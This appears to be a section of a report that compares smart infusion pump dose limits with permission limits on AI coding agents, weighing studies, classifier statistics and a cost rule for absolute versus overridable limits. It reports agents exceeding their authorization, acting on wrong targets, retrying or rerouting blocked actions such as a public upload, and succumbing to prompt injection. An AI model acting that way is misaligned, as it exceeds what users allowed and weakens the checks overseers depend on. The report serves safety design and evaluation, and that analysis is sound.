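An infusion order states the patient, drug and dose, but a user's request to an agent often leaves out something just as important. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle such requests. The researchers wrote 32 versions of the request for each of 69 software maintenance tasks, varying how clearly it stated the action and the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode carried out the requests with approval prompts turned off.

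When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8 to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent and model. These rates don't describe everyday use, because only one of the 32 versions was fully explicit. But as with "cancel my job", unclear targets were the main reason agents acted on the wrong object. Signs that a mistake could affect a live system barely made them less likely to act.

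Agents would be of little use if they refused to fill in missing details. *MobileGrail* (2026) distinguishes between completing a request and adding a new action to it. If a user asks an agent to add a hotel's address to a calendar event, the agent may look up the address in the booking confirmation. But the user hasn't authorized the agent to follow an instruction in the confirmation to forward the itinerary to a stranger. By this standard, an agent may look up a job number when only one job fits the request, but choosing among several similar jobs is a guess.

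Models can do well when the authorization is complete. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guardrails by giving them a written policy, a proposed action and evidence about who had permission. The action stayed the same while the evidence changed. For example, a refund might be allowed in one case and forbidden in another because someone had withdrawn permission. Two of the eight judged all 160 cases correctly. A filter designed to detect harmful content allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions, because a refund doesn't look harmful in itself.

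The perfect scores suggest that part of the classifier's difficulty comes from incomplete requests. They don't prove it, because Jing and colleagues used different models and neater cases than Anthropic did.

Asking the user is the obvious remedy, but *AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents seldom asked for clarification, even when the limits on a task were unclear. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was 14.0% when the agent consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% when it didn't. Asking may have helped, or the more cautious agents may have asked more often.

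Zhang and colleagues also show that checking whether an action is dangerous isn't enough. Agents overstepped about as often when no direct harm would follow (20.8%) as when it would (17.9%). In their opening example, a user asks which emails she could delete, and the agent deletes some promotions. She loses nothing important, but she had asked only for suggestions.

A confirmation can turn an incomplete request into something closer to an order. In *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), the software shows the user the exact action and its consequences, and approval covers that action once. If any detail changes, the user has to approve it again. For "cancel my job", the prompt could show the job's name, owner and running time. Confirmation interrupts the user, so it makes most sense when the request leaves a real choice open.

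A precise request can still be wrong, as the albumin order was. If the user confirms the wrong job, the agent will cancel it as instructed.

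## Whether the limits reduced harm

Hospitals buy smart pumps to prevent injuries. Some researchers have counted injuries, but most of the evidence is about alerts that nurses acted on, errors that pumps intercepted, or errors that reached patients. Pumps automatically log thousands of the alerts that nurses acted on. Injuries are much rarer, and someone has to look for them in patients' records.

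### From an alert to an injury

Suppose a nurse enters 5 instead of 0.5 for a baby's fentanyl, sees a warning and corrects the dose. The pump has intercepted an error, and its log shows an alert followed by a change. If another nurse cancels an infusion after a warning because the doctor has just stopped the drug, the log looks much the same, but there was no error. If a third nurse enters 5 by mistake and overrides the warning, the error reaches the baby, but it causes an injury only if the extra fentanyl does harm before someone notices.

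| Outcome | Usual source | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Alert followed by a change | Pump log | Whether the first entry was wrong |
| Error intercepted | Pump log and a clinician's judgment | Whether the error would have hurt anyone |
| Error reaching a patient | Observers who compare infusions with orders | Whether it did hurt anyone |
| Injury | Patients' records | Injuries that nobody recognized |

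*Benefits and Risks of Using Smart Pumps to Reduce Medication Error Rates* (Ohashi, Dalleur and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 21 studies and found that several counted canceled or reprogrammed alerts as potentially prevented errors. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* (Blandford, Furniss and colleagues, 2016) points out that most of those 21 studies relied on override logs or on unreliable measures of error and injury, such as voluntary staff reports.

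The apparent benefit of the limits can vary more than a hundredfold depending on which outcome is counted. According to *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, one study's pumps "averted" 36,942 deviations from the limits in 124,229 programmings. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* appears to describe the same study, but says the pumps prevented 1,136 errors and perhaps 300 injuries. The 300 is an estimate of what might have happened, and equals one possible injury for every 123 deviations. A Spanish study, *Intravenous drug infusion safety through smart pumps* (2014), recorded 3,481 alerts and counted avoided errors in 807 infusions.

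### The 2002 trial

Only one study that Ohashi and colleagues reviewed was a randomized controlled trial. Rothschild, Keohane and colleagues ran it in 2002 and published it in 2005 as *A controlled trial of smart infusion pumps to improve medication safety in critically ill patients*. It covered 744 admissions for heart surgery. The researchers switched the pumps' dose checking on or off every eight weeks, so a gradual improvement in care would have affected both groups about equally.

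There were 2.03 serious errors per 100 patient-pump-days (days of treatment on the study pumps) with dose checking off and 2.41 with it on. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.124). A range calculated from the p-value runs from about 5% fewer serious errors with checking on to about 50% more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely for those pumps as the staff used them, but the trial doesn't show that dose checking made care more dangerous.

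The pumps started outside the drug library, which checks doses, and nurses bypassed it in about a quarter of eligible infusions. Ohashi and colleagues report that the share bypassing it was 68% for propofol and 61% for insulin, both of which are dangerous in overdose. Every limit in the library was soft. On a simulated ward, Trbovich and colleagues found that nurses corrected 75% of wrong doses that exceeded a hard limit and ran the rest in basic mode. A trial with hard limits might have had a different result.

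Rothschild and colleagues also recalculated their results as if nurses had used the software correctly. Potentially harmful errors in the periods with checking on would have fallen 83%, from 2.12 to 0.36 per 100 patient-pump-days. Ohashi and colleagues report that the same correction lowers preventable injuries from 0.28 to 0.18, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

The researchers did not observe these lower rates but calculated them by judging which errors correct use would have prevented and leaving those errors out. This assumes that nurses would keep using the drug library and heed the warnings that mattered, but users of Baxter's pumps overrode 93% of soft-limit alerts. The correction also invalidates the comparison between the alternating periods. By the same method, a hospital could recalculate the results for the periods with checking off as if a second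 nurse had caught every wrong dose, and conclude that it didn't need the software.

The recalculation is still a useful estimate of how much protection the hospital lost through bypass and overrides. It also suggests that almost two-thirds of the preventable injuries would have happened even if nurses had used the pumps perfectly.

The hypothetical reduction in the injury rate was 0.10. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* gives it as 0.18, which was the rate that remained after the correction.

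### How many injuries a dose limit could prevent

Another way to judge the pumps is to count the injuries that involved an error a pump could have detected. In *Programmable Infusion Pumps in ICUs*, Nuckols, Bower and colleagues (2008) reviewed the records of 4,604 intensive care patients at two hospitals, before and after they replaced conventional pumps with smart ones. They found 100 preventable injuries from intravenous drugs. Only four involved errors of the kind the smart pumps' safety features address, two before the change and two after.

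Overdoses contributed to 29 of the 100 injuries, so at least 25 of these overdoses were of a kind the pumps weren't designed to catch. More often, staff failed to monitor the patient for a problem (37 injuries) or to act once one appeared (45). A dose limit can't help if a patient on a normal dose of morphine stops breathing properly and nobody checks.

If smart pumps could prevent only 4% of these injuries, a trial would need about 430,000 intensive care patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. This assumes the injury rate that Nuckols and colleagues found. The 2002 trial, which did not find fewer injuries, had 744 admissions in total. It would almost certainly have missed a 4% reduction even if the pumps worked as designed.

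The 4% rests on only four matching cases, so the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. The share might also be higher for pumps that check more. These pumps checked only for duplicate infusions and for continuous doses outside the hospital's range. Those in the English trusts that Sutherland and colleagues studied also refused doses of drugs such as antibiotics, which nurses give in separate doses. Reviewers may also miss a pump error if nobody wrote it down and the patient was already very ill.

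A count of injuries also weights them all equally, so a hundredfold overdose that kills a patient counts the same as a brief drop in blood pressure. A hospital might reasonably buy the pumps just to prevent fatal overdoses.

A 2005 survey of one hospital by Husch and colleagues suggests that smart pumps can prevent even less. As Blandford and colleagues summarize it, observers compared running infusions with their orders and found 37 wrong rates and 14 wrong medicines. The pumps were conventional, and the researchers judged that smart pumps would have prevented only one of these errors. They thought links to electronic orders and barcodes could have prevented more.

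A survey like this is likely to miss the errors that dose limits catch best. Observers record what is running when they reach the bed, and an infusion that runs too fast ends early. In the hydromorphone case that ISMP described, a bag that should have lasted eight hours emptied in one. An observer who checked the bed once would have been one-eighth as likely to find that bag running as a bag infusing at the correct rate.

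But claims of large savings from smart pumps are inconsistent with actual injury rates. Ohashi and colleagues cite an estimate that an 860-bed medical center saved $29.12 million a year. The estimate multiplies 3,328 intercepted errors by $8,750, the average cost of a preventable injury, as if every error would have injured someone. Suppose every bed held a patient on a pump every day of the year, and these patients had the same injury rate as the heart surgery patients in the 2002 trial, 0.28 per 100 patient-pump-days. The hospital would then have about 880 preventable injuries a year, so the pumps could hardly have prevented 3,328.

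### Hospitals that improved after buying smart pumps

Before-and-after studies are more favorable. Ohashi and colleagues say that smart pumps cut reported medication errors by 73% at a pediatric hospital. According to *Systemic Defenses to Prevent Intravenous Medication Errors in Hospitals* (Kuitunen, Niittynen and colleagues, 2020), this was a fall from 3.1 to 0.8 reported errors per 1,000 doses, but the hospital had introduced standard drug concentrations and new labels along with the pumps.

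Standard concentrations can make a large difference on their own, because staff no longer have to calculate a different mixture for each child. The same review includes a project in neonatal units that combined standard concentrations with preparation protocols and training. The share of inaccurately prepared infusions fell from 54.7% to 23%. Smart pumps may have contributed to the 73%, but how much is unknown.

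Another study followed smart pumps for patient-controlled pain relief, which deliver a dose when the patient presses a button. After the hospital introduced the pumps, an automated surveillance system recorded 22% fewer injuries, while voluntary staff reports fell by 72%. The voluntary reports alone would have made the effect look more than three times as large. Staff may file fewer reports after a safety project because they are busy with new equipment or assume the problem is solved. The 22% drop is one of the few favorable results that concern injuries, but the study had no comparison group.

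At an Australian hospital, errors fell by 79% when nurses used the dose checking software and didn't change significantly when they didn't use it. We would expect this if the software worked, but nurses decided when to use it, and did so for only 62% of infusions. They may have used it for routine infusions and skipped it for urgent or unusual ones, which are easier to get wrong on any pump.

The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality cites a second Australian study that does more to separate the changes, because the hospital made them one at a time:

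| Stage | Medication administration errors |
|---|---|
| Before either change | 16.6% |
| After pharmacists began to annotate medication charts | 8.1% |
| After smart pumps | 3.9% |

The error rate roughly halved after the pharmacists' notes began, and roughly halved again after the pumps arrived. The second drop is reasonable evidence that the pumps reduced errors, though the rate was already falling before they arrived and might have kept falling without them. If the changes caused both drops, the notes prevented about twice as many errors per 100 doses as the pumps did.

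Hospitals may also buy safer pumps because they have just had a bad year. The next year would probably be better with any pump, but in a before-and-after study the improvement would look like an effect of the new ones.

### Smart and ordinary pumps side by side

*Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* avoids some of these problems because observers in 16 English hospital trusts saw both smart and ordinary pumps during the same period. Errors affected 10.3% of 640 infusions on smart pumps and 10.8% of 1,202 on ordinary pumps (p = 0.8).

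This is weaker evidence against smart pumps than it looks. The drug library had no suitable entry for a third of the smart-pump infusions, and staff didn't always use it for the rest, so only 356 of the 640 infusions (56%) ran through it. The study was also too small to compare pump types reliably, and the figures are compatible with a true reduction of nearly a third. However, error rates were no lower when nurses used the library than when they didn't.

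Many of the errors were also ones that no dose limit could affect, such as an infusion without a written order. Very dangerous doses were too rare for the study to assess. In the English pump logs that Sutherland and colleagues examined, pharmacists rated 110 refused doses as potentially catastrophic, or about one for every 3,100 library infusions. At that rate, the observers would probably have seen none among the study's 640 infusions.

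The survey gave stronger evidence for replacing gravity drips, which have no pump. They made up 8% of infusions but 31% of the wrong rates, including eight of the 12 most serious ones. The only error that observers rated as likely to cause harm also involved a gravity drip. A patient received the antibiotic vancomycin too fast and in half the required volume of fluid, and had pain and red lumps along the arm.

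*The frequency of intravenous medication administration errors related to smart infusion pumps* used a similar method in ten US hospitals. Observers found at least one error in 699 of 1,164 infusions (60%), but many were breaches of hospital policy, such as missing labels. Only five errors were serious enough to require extra monitoring or risk temporary harm. All the hospitals used smart pumps, so the study can't show whether ordinary pumps would have done worse.

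Smart pumps probably explain little of the difference in error rates among the three surveys. According to the English study, errors of at least that severity affected 3.8% of infusions in the survey by Husch and colleagues, where the pumps were conventional. The rate was 1.1% in England, where about a third of infusions used smart pumps, and 0.4% in the ten US hospitals. But Husch and colleagues judged that smart pumps would have prevented only one of the errors they found. Their survey also took place more than a decade before the English one, and hospitals made many other changes in between, including electronic prescribing and barcodes in the US.

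### What the reviews conclude

Reviews of this evidence reach different conclusions partly because they count different outcomes. Ohashi and colleagues conclude that smart pumps reduce programming errors but don't eliminate them, and that most of the reduction comes from hard limits. They included intercepted errors from pump logs, which almost always make the pumps look useful because the logs contain no comparison with ordinary pumps.

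Kuitunen and colleagues gave more weight to controlled comparisons. They conclude that smart pumps are unlikely to reduce intravenous medication errors, whether they have soft limits alone or hard limits as well. They rated the evidence from the 2002 trial as moderate quality and the evidence from several before-and-after studies as low quality. Their conclusion about hard limits seems too firm, because they also report that nurses on the simulated ward corrected 75% of doses beyond a hard limit when using a smart pump, compared with 38% when using a traditional one.

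The newest review comes from Spain's health technology assessment agency. In *Beneficios y riesgos en el uso de bombas de infusión inteligentes* ("Benefits and risks of using smart infusion pumps"), Sánchez Piedra, Roncal Redín and Martín Sánchez (2026) started from Ohashi and colleagues' review. They rated confidence in that review as low because it had no registered protocol and didn't formally assess the studies for bias. They then looked for newer studies and selected five, all before-and-after comparisons at serious risk of bias. Four concerned links to electronic records.

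The fifth was the only new study of smart pumps on their own. A 500-bed hospital for mothers and children installed 1,045 of them in one ten-hour day, and researchers compared incident reports from the year before with those from the next two years. This kind of evidence exaggerated the benefit in the pain relief study.

Sánchez Piedra and colleagues conclude that smart pumps can improve safety, especially when hospitals link them to clinical records, but that evidence on injuries and deaths is very limited. This conclusion is fair, since more than twenty years after the 2002 trial, none of these reviews includes a randomized trial of pumps that have hard limits and start in the drug library.

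It is reasonable to believe that hard limits prevent some severe injuries, because pumps have blocked doses many times the maximum, and at least some of those doses would have harmed patients. The evidence doesn't show that a hospital's total number of drug injuries falls noticeably. Very large programming errors cause only a small share of those injuries, so preventing them could have little effect on the total.

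### Harm in AI agent sessions

Companies that sell AI agents can make the same mistake about outcomes. Anthropic reports that about 10% of Claude Code sessions at Gusto since mid-May 2026 included a classifier denial, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But some denials prevent damage and others block harmless commands, just as some pump alerts stop safe infusions, so the 10% alone doesn't show how much harm the classifier prevented.

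Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions is more useful because it covers harmful actions in real work. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions were all from May and June 2026 and came from accounts whose holders had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis. A model graded the sessions on two scales from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

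The 6.3% and 2.4% figures cover only harm that scored 7 or more, but Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested. The company didn't report the number of sessions, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the gap might be due to chance.

The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, and the safety systems may have flagged one mode more readily than the other. Here is a hypothetical case in which both modes are equally dangerous and the systems flag every harmful session:

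| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 60 | 60 |
| Flagged sessions | 952 | 2,500 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The share of flagged sessions that were harmful may be lower in auto mode only because the systems flagged more harmless sessions there. They might flag a session in which the agent tries something alarming, even if the classifier blocks it and nothing goes wrong. Auto mode also allows longer sessions, with more commands that could trigger a flag. If the systems instead flagged auto mode sessions less often, the real difference in harm would be larger than the one in Anthropic's figures. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the share of all sessions that were flagged in each mode.

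Self-selection by users is harder to correct for. In May and June, auto mode was not yet the default, so its users had chosen it. They may have known the tool better, given clearer instructions or kept better backups. Others, like Kunsman at Gusto, chose manual approval for their most dangerous work. Accounts that agreed to share data may also differ from the rest. For example, a bank that keeps its code private might have more to lose from a harmful command and would be less likely to appear in the sample.

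The comparison also doesn't show how well people judge the prompts they see, so it can't show whether a developer who reads every prompt does worse than the classifier. Some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that a broad allow rule let through without a prompt, and that auto mode would have sent to the classifier. Counting that harm is fair when comparing the two modes as people use them, just as the 2002 trial was right to count errors that nurses made outside the drug library.

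### A trial for AI agents

A randomized trial could answer most of these questions. A company would randomly assign teams of developers to start in manual approval or auto mode, and compare serious unrequested harm across all their sessions, including those the safety systems hadn't flagged. It would assign whole teams because developers share code and can damage one another's work. Alternating periods, as in 2002, would need fewer teams, but developers who had just spent weeks without prompts might approve them more carelessly at first.

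A model could grade every session and pass the worst ones to human reviewers, who would not know which mode the team was in. The reviewers could ask the developers whether they had lost data and how long it took to recover. That would separate harmful actions from actual damage, which pump studies rarely do.

Such a trial would be far easier to run than one that counts injuries from infusions. Suppose 1 in 2,000 sessions with manual approval caused serious unrequested harm and auto mode halved that rate. If sessions were independent, about 100,000 in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Sessions from the same team tend to be alike, so the trial would need more sessions. When Anthropic changed the default in August 2026, it could have run the trial by giving a random half of new users the new setting a few months before the rest.

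The analysis should keep each team in the group it was assigned to, even if its developers later change modes. Some developers who start in manual approval will tire of the prompts and turn on bypass mode. If an agent then deletes a live database, that harm should count against manual approval, because the developer turned off the checks in response to the prompts.

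## When an AI agent's limit should be absolute

For now, companies have to decide without such a trial which of an agent's limits people may override. The hospital evidence favors hard limits where most blocked doses are errors, unless staff can easily bypass the pump's drug library. AI agents already have several limits that no approval can override during use, though most have an owner who can change them.

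### Absolute limits that already exist

Anthropic designed Claude Code's classifier to never approve actions on its `hard_deny` list, such as data exfiltration. The user can still leave auto mode or run the command themselves, so the limit applies only to the agent.

A hard limit here is one that a user's permission can't lift, but the classifier can still miss cases that the limit covers. A pump blocks every entry above its hard limit, whereas an earlier version of the classifier missed 5.7% of Anthropic's synthetic attempts to leak data.

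Deny rules are ordinary software, and they apply in every mode. A rule that names a whole tool hides that tool from the model. How hard a deny rule is to remove depends on who wrote it. Developers can delete their own rules mid-task, and Anthropic says the change takes effect from the agent's next tool call. Only an administrator can remove a deny rule from managed settings.

The operating system enforces the sandbox, but by default Claude Code can retry a sandboxed command outside it. In bypass mode, that retry needs no permission prompt. A strict setting turns the retry off.

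| Limit | What enforces it | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in `hard_deny` rule | A classifier | The user, by leaving auto mode or editing their settings |
| Developer's deny rule | Claude Code | The developer, at any time |
| Managed deny rule | Claude Code | An administrator |
| Strict sandbox | The operating system | Whoever controls the sandbox settings |
| Trained rule | The model itself | The company that trains the model |

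Some overridable limits become absolute when nobody is there to override them. If an agent in Claude Code's auto or bypass mode tries to delete the user's home directory, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown, and Anthropic says Claude Code refuses the command if nobody answers. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses further deletions of this kind immediately until the user sends a new message. For automated runs, a mode called `dontAsk` refuses every action that would otherwise trigger a prompt.

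Claude Code also refuses an action if Anthropic's server was supposed to review it but returned no verdict. Codex, by contrast, runs without an organization's requirements if it can't get them.

### Rules trained into the model

AI companies also train models to refuse certain actions. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behavior Anthropic wants from its models, includes a set of hard constraints. One is that Claude should never give significant help to a bioweapons attack. Users and administrators can't lift a hard constraint, but Anthropic can by revising the document and retraining the model. The constitution covers the company's general-access models, and Anthropic says some of its specialized models don't fully fit it.

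OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. The current version was released on October 29, 2026, with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found the "red line" principles unchanged. Root-level rules, the highest level, still come only from the Spec, while users can explicitly override user-level rules. The rule telling the model to control the side effects of its actions moved from root to user level, so users can now override a limit that was formally absolute. Mowshowitz dislikes the change but reports the view of Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

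A deny rule stops a command after the model produces it, while a trained rule only makes the model less likely to produce it. If the training fails, nothing else checks the command. Both companies acknowledge that training is imperfect. Anthropic says that Claude's behavior might not always reflect the constitution's ideals, and OpenAI says that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* ["OpenAI's Model Spec now governs remembering"]).

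Trained behavior also varies from model to model, as Trajectory Labs' prompt injection tests showed. Without automatic review, 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. Even at that rate, a company whose agents met 100,000 such attacks would expect about 90 to succeed.

Rules trained into a model have an advantage over software limits, because they stay with the model in bypass mode and can cover commands that no rule writer anticipated. The closest hospital equivalent is a nurse's training. A nurse who knows that 1.0 is an unusual dose of noradrenaline may stop even when the pump is in basic mode, but no hospital would remove its hard limits for that reason.

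### Where the comparison with pumps weakens

Approving an agent's command is harder than overriding a pump's limit, because the nurse made the entry that triggered the limit, while the developer may not know why the model chose the command.

This separation of roles helps absolute limits hold. A nurse whose dose is blocked can switch to basic mode, but an agent has no authority to change its own mode. The developer has to do it, and may not care enough about the agent's idea to bother. A developer who does care can move a terminal session from auto mode to Manual mode with one press of Shift+Tab. Bypass mode takes more planning, since Anthropic makes it available only in sessions that the developer started with it enabled.

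Agents also go wrong in more ways than a nurse at a keypad. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action:

- It is overeager, and goes further than the user would approve.
- It honestly misjudges what the action will affect.
- It follows instructions that an attacker has planted.
- It pursues a goal of its own, which Anthropic said in March 2026 that it didn't see in practice.

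An AI agent's honest mistakes closely resemble programming errors at a pump, such as a misplaced decimal point. Attacks don't, because an attacker can try one wording after another until something gets through. A guardrail may therefore miss far more attacks than its miss rate on ordinary actions suggests. The attacker can also make a request look routine to the person who approves it. An absolute limit leaves no approver to deceive, which is a reason to set one on the actions attackers want most, such as sending out passwords.

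Tool calls also have no common scale. A hospital can set a hard limit far above the usual dose, but nobody can measure deletions and uploads on one scale and block everything above a threshold. Whoever owns the limits has to sort actions by what they affect, where the data goes and whether anyone can undo them, and can make mistakes in doing so.

Finally, one flaw can recur across many copies of a model. A nurse who confuses two units harms one patient, and the nurse at the next bed probably doesn't make the same mistake that night. But if a model treats any database with "old" in its name as abandoned, a company running 500 sessions of that model could lose several live databases overnight. An absolute limit on deletion would protect all of them, but a badly chosen limit would obstruct all 500 sessions.

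An agent can pass a mistake on to subagents, which are other agents that it starts and gives tasks. A subagent receives the main agent's instruction in place of a user's message, so a task that the user never requested would look authorized. Claude Code's classifier therefore checks the task before the subagent starts.

### What an agent does after a block

When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without trying to get around the block. According to Mowshowitz, the new Model Spec similarly prohibits evading restrictions through delegation or indirect action. Agents have still sometimes looked for another way to do what a limit had just stopped.

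A second attempt after a block is often harmless and useful. Anthropic says a wrongly blocked action typically leads to one retry, because the agent reconsiders and usually finds an alternative, but a nurse whose patient needs 0.9 micrograms of noradrenaline has no such alternative.

But repeated attempts give an imperfect limit more chances to fail. If a classifier misses a share *m* of harmful attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts gets through is

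1 − (1 − m)^k

At the 17% miss rate that Anthropic reported for overreaching actions, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts gets past the classifier is 43%. Real attempts aren't independent. The true figure could be lower if the agent repeats much the same command, since the classifier will probably block it again, or higher if each new version looks more innocent than the last.

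In auto mode, Claude Code brings in a person after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Users can't change these thresholds. If the person approves the action, auto mode resumes. In an automated run with nobody to ask, Claude Code still refuses the action, but the agent keeps working.

Escalating to a person also weakens the hard limit. The classifier is paused while approval prompts are active, so a person could apparently approve even an action on the `hard_deny` list, although a managed deny rule would still block it. Three refusals in a row should make a reviewer suspicious, but nobody has measured whether they do.

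### A rule for choosing

The rule below is this report's own, and nobody has tested it on a real system. It compares the expected cost of an absolute limit with that of an overridable one, using five quantities:

- *q* is the share of triggers (actions that reach the limit) that are legitimate.
- *B* is the average cost of blocking a legitimate action.
- *H* is the average harm of a wrong action that goes ahead.
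- *r* is the share of wrong actions that a reviewer would stop if the limit were overridable.
- *e* is the share of wrong actions that someone carries out anyway, by leaving the limited mode, if the limit is absolute.

With an overridable limit, the reviewer approves the legitimate actions and misses some of the wrong ones. Ignoring the cost of the prompts, the average cost per trigger is

(1 − q)(1 − r)H

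With an absolute limit, every legitimate action costs *B*, and some wrong actions still happen outside the limited mode:

qB + (1 − q)eH

The absolute limit is cheaper when

(1 − q)(1 − r − e)H > qB

If *e* is at least 1 − *r*, at least as many wrong actions get around the absolute limit as would get past the reviewer. The left side is then zero or negative, so the absolute limit is never the better choice.

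Suppose 100 actions trigger a limit, and 90 of them are legitimate. A reviewer who stops 13.6% of wrong actions (*r*) lets through 8.64 of the other 10 on average, while an absolute limit that 10% of wrong actions evade (*e*) lets through 1. The absolute limit therefore prevents 7.64 more wrong actions but blocks 90 legitimate ones. It is worth having only if the harm from a wrong action (*H*) is more than about 12 times the harm from blocking a legitimate one (*B*), since 90 ÷ 7.64 is about 12.

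If only 25 of the triggers are legitimate, the absolute limit prevents 57.3 more wrong actions and blocks 25 legitimate ones. It is then the better choice when *H* exceeds about 0.44 times *B*, which can be true even if a wrong action does less damage than a mistaken block.

Only some of these inputs are measurements. The 13.6% is the refusal rate of the paid testers who each saw one planted command. The 10% for *e* is an assumption. On the simulated ward, nurses used basic mode to run 25% of the wrong doses that exceeded a hard limit, but there is no equivalent figure for developers. The share of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode isn't equivalent, because those developers chose the mode before any limit had blocked them.

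The 25% for *q* matches the Cincinnati data, where 5 of 20 refusals were not true discrepancies. The 90% is an assumption, but it is close to the English finding that about 89% of the refused doses would have done little or no harm. That was the reviewers' judgment, and doing little or no harm isn't quite the same as being correct.

The table shows how many times larger than *B* the harm *H* has to be under other assumptions:

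| Reviewer stops (r) | Carried out anyway (e) | q = 25% | q = 50% | q = 90% | q = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 10% | 0.44 | 1.3 | 12 | 130 |
| 13.6% | 25% | 0.54 | 1.6 | 15 | 161 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.83 | 2.5 | 23 | 248 |
| 80% | 10% | 3.3 | 10 | 90 | 990 |
| 90% | 10% | Never | Never | Never | Never |

The share of legitimate triggers, *q*, usually matters most. Raising it from 25% to 90% makes the required harm 27 times larger, whatever the values of *r* and *e*. An absolute limit is also much harder to justify when the reviewer is a careful engineer who stops 80% of wrong actions than when reviewers stop 13.6%, as the testers did. A company that wants to use the rule should therefore measure *r* among its own developers by planting harmless copies of dangerous commands.

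The rule leaves out some drawbacks of each kind of limit. Override prompts take time, and reviewers sometimes refuse legitimate actions, which favors an absolute limit. But a person who leaves the limited mode to get past one absolute limit may also lose the protection of the other limits, as nurses do in basic mode, which favors an overridable limit.

### Three actions

The examples below apply the rule to three kinds of action, with sending data split into two cases. The values of *q*, *B* and *H* are invented for illustration. Throughout, *r* is 13.6% and *e* is 10%.

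| Action | Legitimate share (q) | Cost of a block (B) | Harm if wrong (H) | H ÷ B | H ÷ B needed | Cheaper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a production database | 50% | $50 | $50,000 | 1,000 | 1.3 | Absolute |
| Sending customer records to an unlisted address | 80% | $100 | $10,000 | 100 | 5.2 | Absolute |
| Sending other data to an unlisted address | 99.8% | $100 | $100 | 1 | About 630 | Overridable |
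| Installing a package the project already lists | 99.9% | $20 | $10,000 | 500 | About 1,300 | Overridable |

**Deleting a production database.** A production database is one that customers are using. The case for an absolute limit is strong because a block causes little inconvenience. The agent can still write the command for the developer to check and run. Under these assumptions, the absolute limit is the better choice unless more than 99.8% of attempted deletions are legitimate. Even with a reviewer who stops 80% of wrong deletions, it remains the better choice until about 99% of attempts are legitimate.

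By default, Claude Code's classifier blocks changes to production systems and the deletion of databases the agent didn't create, but a developer can lift such a block by naming the action and the specific target. A company that wants an absolute limit could add a managed deny rule, although a deletion inside a Python script might not match it. Giving the agent a database account without permission to delete anything would be safer, because it would block deletions however the command is written.

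**Sending data outside the organization.** Whether this limit should be absolute depends on how the company defines it. Suppose its agents try to send data to unlisted outside addresses 1,000 times a month, and 10 of those attempts are wrong. Customer records make up 40 of the 1,000 attempts and 8 of the 10 wrong ones. With the costs in the table, the company's choices look like this:

| Limit | Cost of blocked legitimate actions | Harm from wrong actions | Total |
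|---|---|---|---|
| Overridable for everything | $0 | $69,300 | $69,300 |
| Absolute for everything | $99,000 | $8,000 | $107,000 |
| Absolute for customer records only | $3,200 | $8,200 | $11,400 |

If the company had to treat every attempt alike, it should choose an overridable limit. But it would save far more by treating customer records separately than by choosing correctly between an overridable and an absolute limit for everything. Anthropic's rule also covers less than all outside traffic. Users and administrators can list trusted domains, storage and services, and the classifier treats any other destination as a possible leak.

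One of the company's incidents shows why a list of destinations is useful. An upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic reports that the classifier denied this and asked the user what to do. The report and the user's purpose were the same in both attempts, so only the destination made the second one dangerous. Blocking it caused a short delay while someone fixed the drive.

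Software projects rely on packages of code that other people wrote, and agents install them constantly. Some packages are malicious, but if nobody could override a limit on installing packages, it would stop ordinary work many times a day. The rule therefore favors an overridable limit, even though a bad package could do $10,000 of damage.

That doesn't make a prompt for every package a good idea. A malicious package has an ordinary name, so people may stop a smaller share than the 13.6% in the experiment. The rule also doesn't account for the time the prompts would take. Claude Code's classifier lets the agent install packages that the project's files already list, but blocks commands that download code and run it immediately. If the company has an internal registry of approved packages, the classifier also blocks attempts to get around it. A company could reasonably make the registry block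 absolute, since a developer with a good reason to use an outside package can ask to have it added. For everything else, a sandbox that keeps passwords and customer data out of the package's reach would reduce *H*, even if nobody spots the malicious package.

### Objections to absolute limits

Some exceptions are justified. A faulty table in a live database might be corrupting customers' accounts while the administrator is asleep, and deleting it might be the quickest remedy. An absolute limit on deletions would stop the agent from helping.

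A hard limit on the agent wouldn't stop the developer, who can run the command personally. This is the biggest difference between agents and pumps. A patient who needs noradrenaline needs it from a pump, so a hard limit can delay treatment, while a limit on an agent usually blocks only one way of getting the work done. Anthropic says a developer can get past a hard deny by running the command personally or by switching out of auto mode. Running the command is safer because it leaves the agent's limits in place, while switching out of auto mode brings back any broad allow rules.

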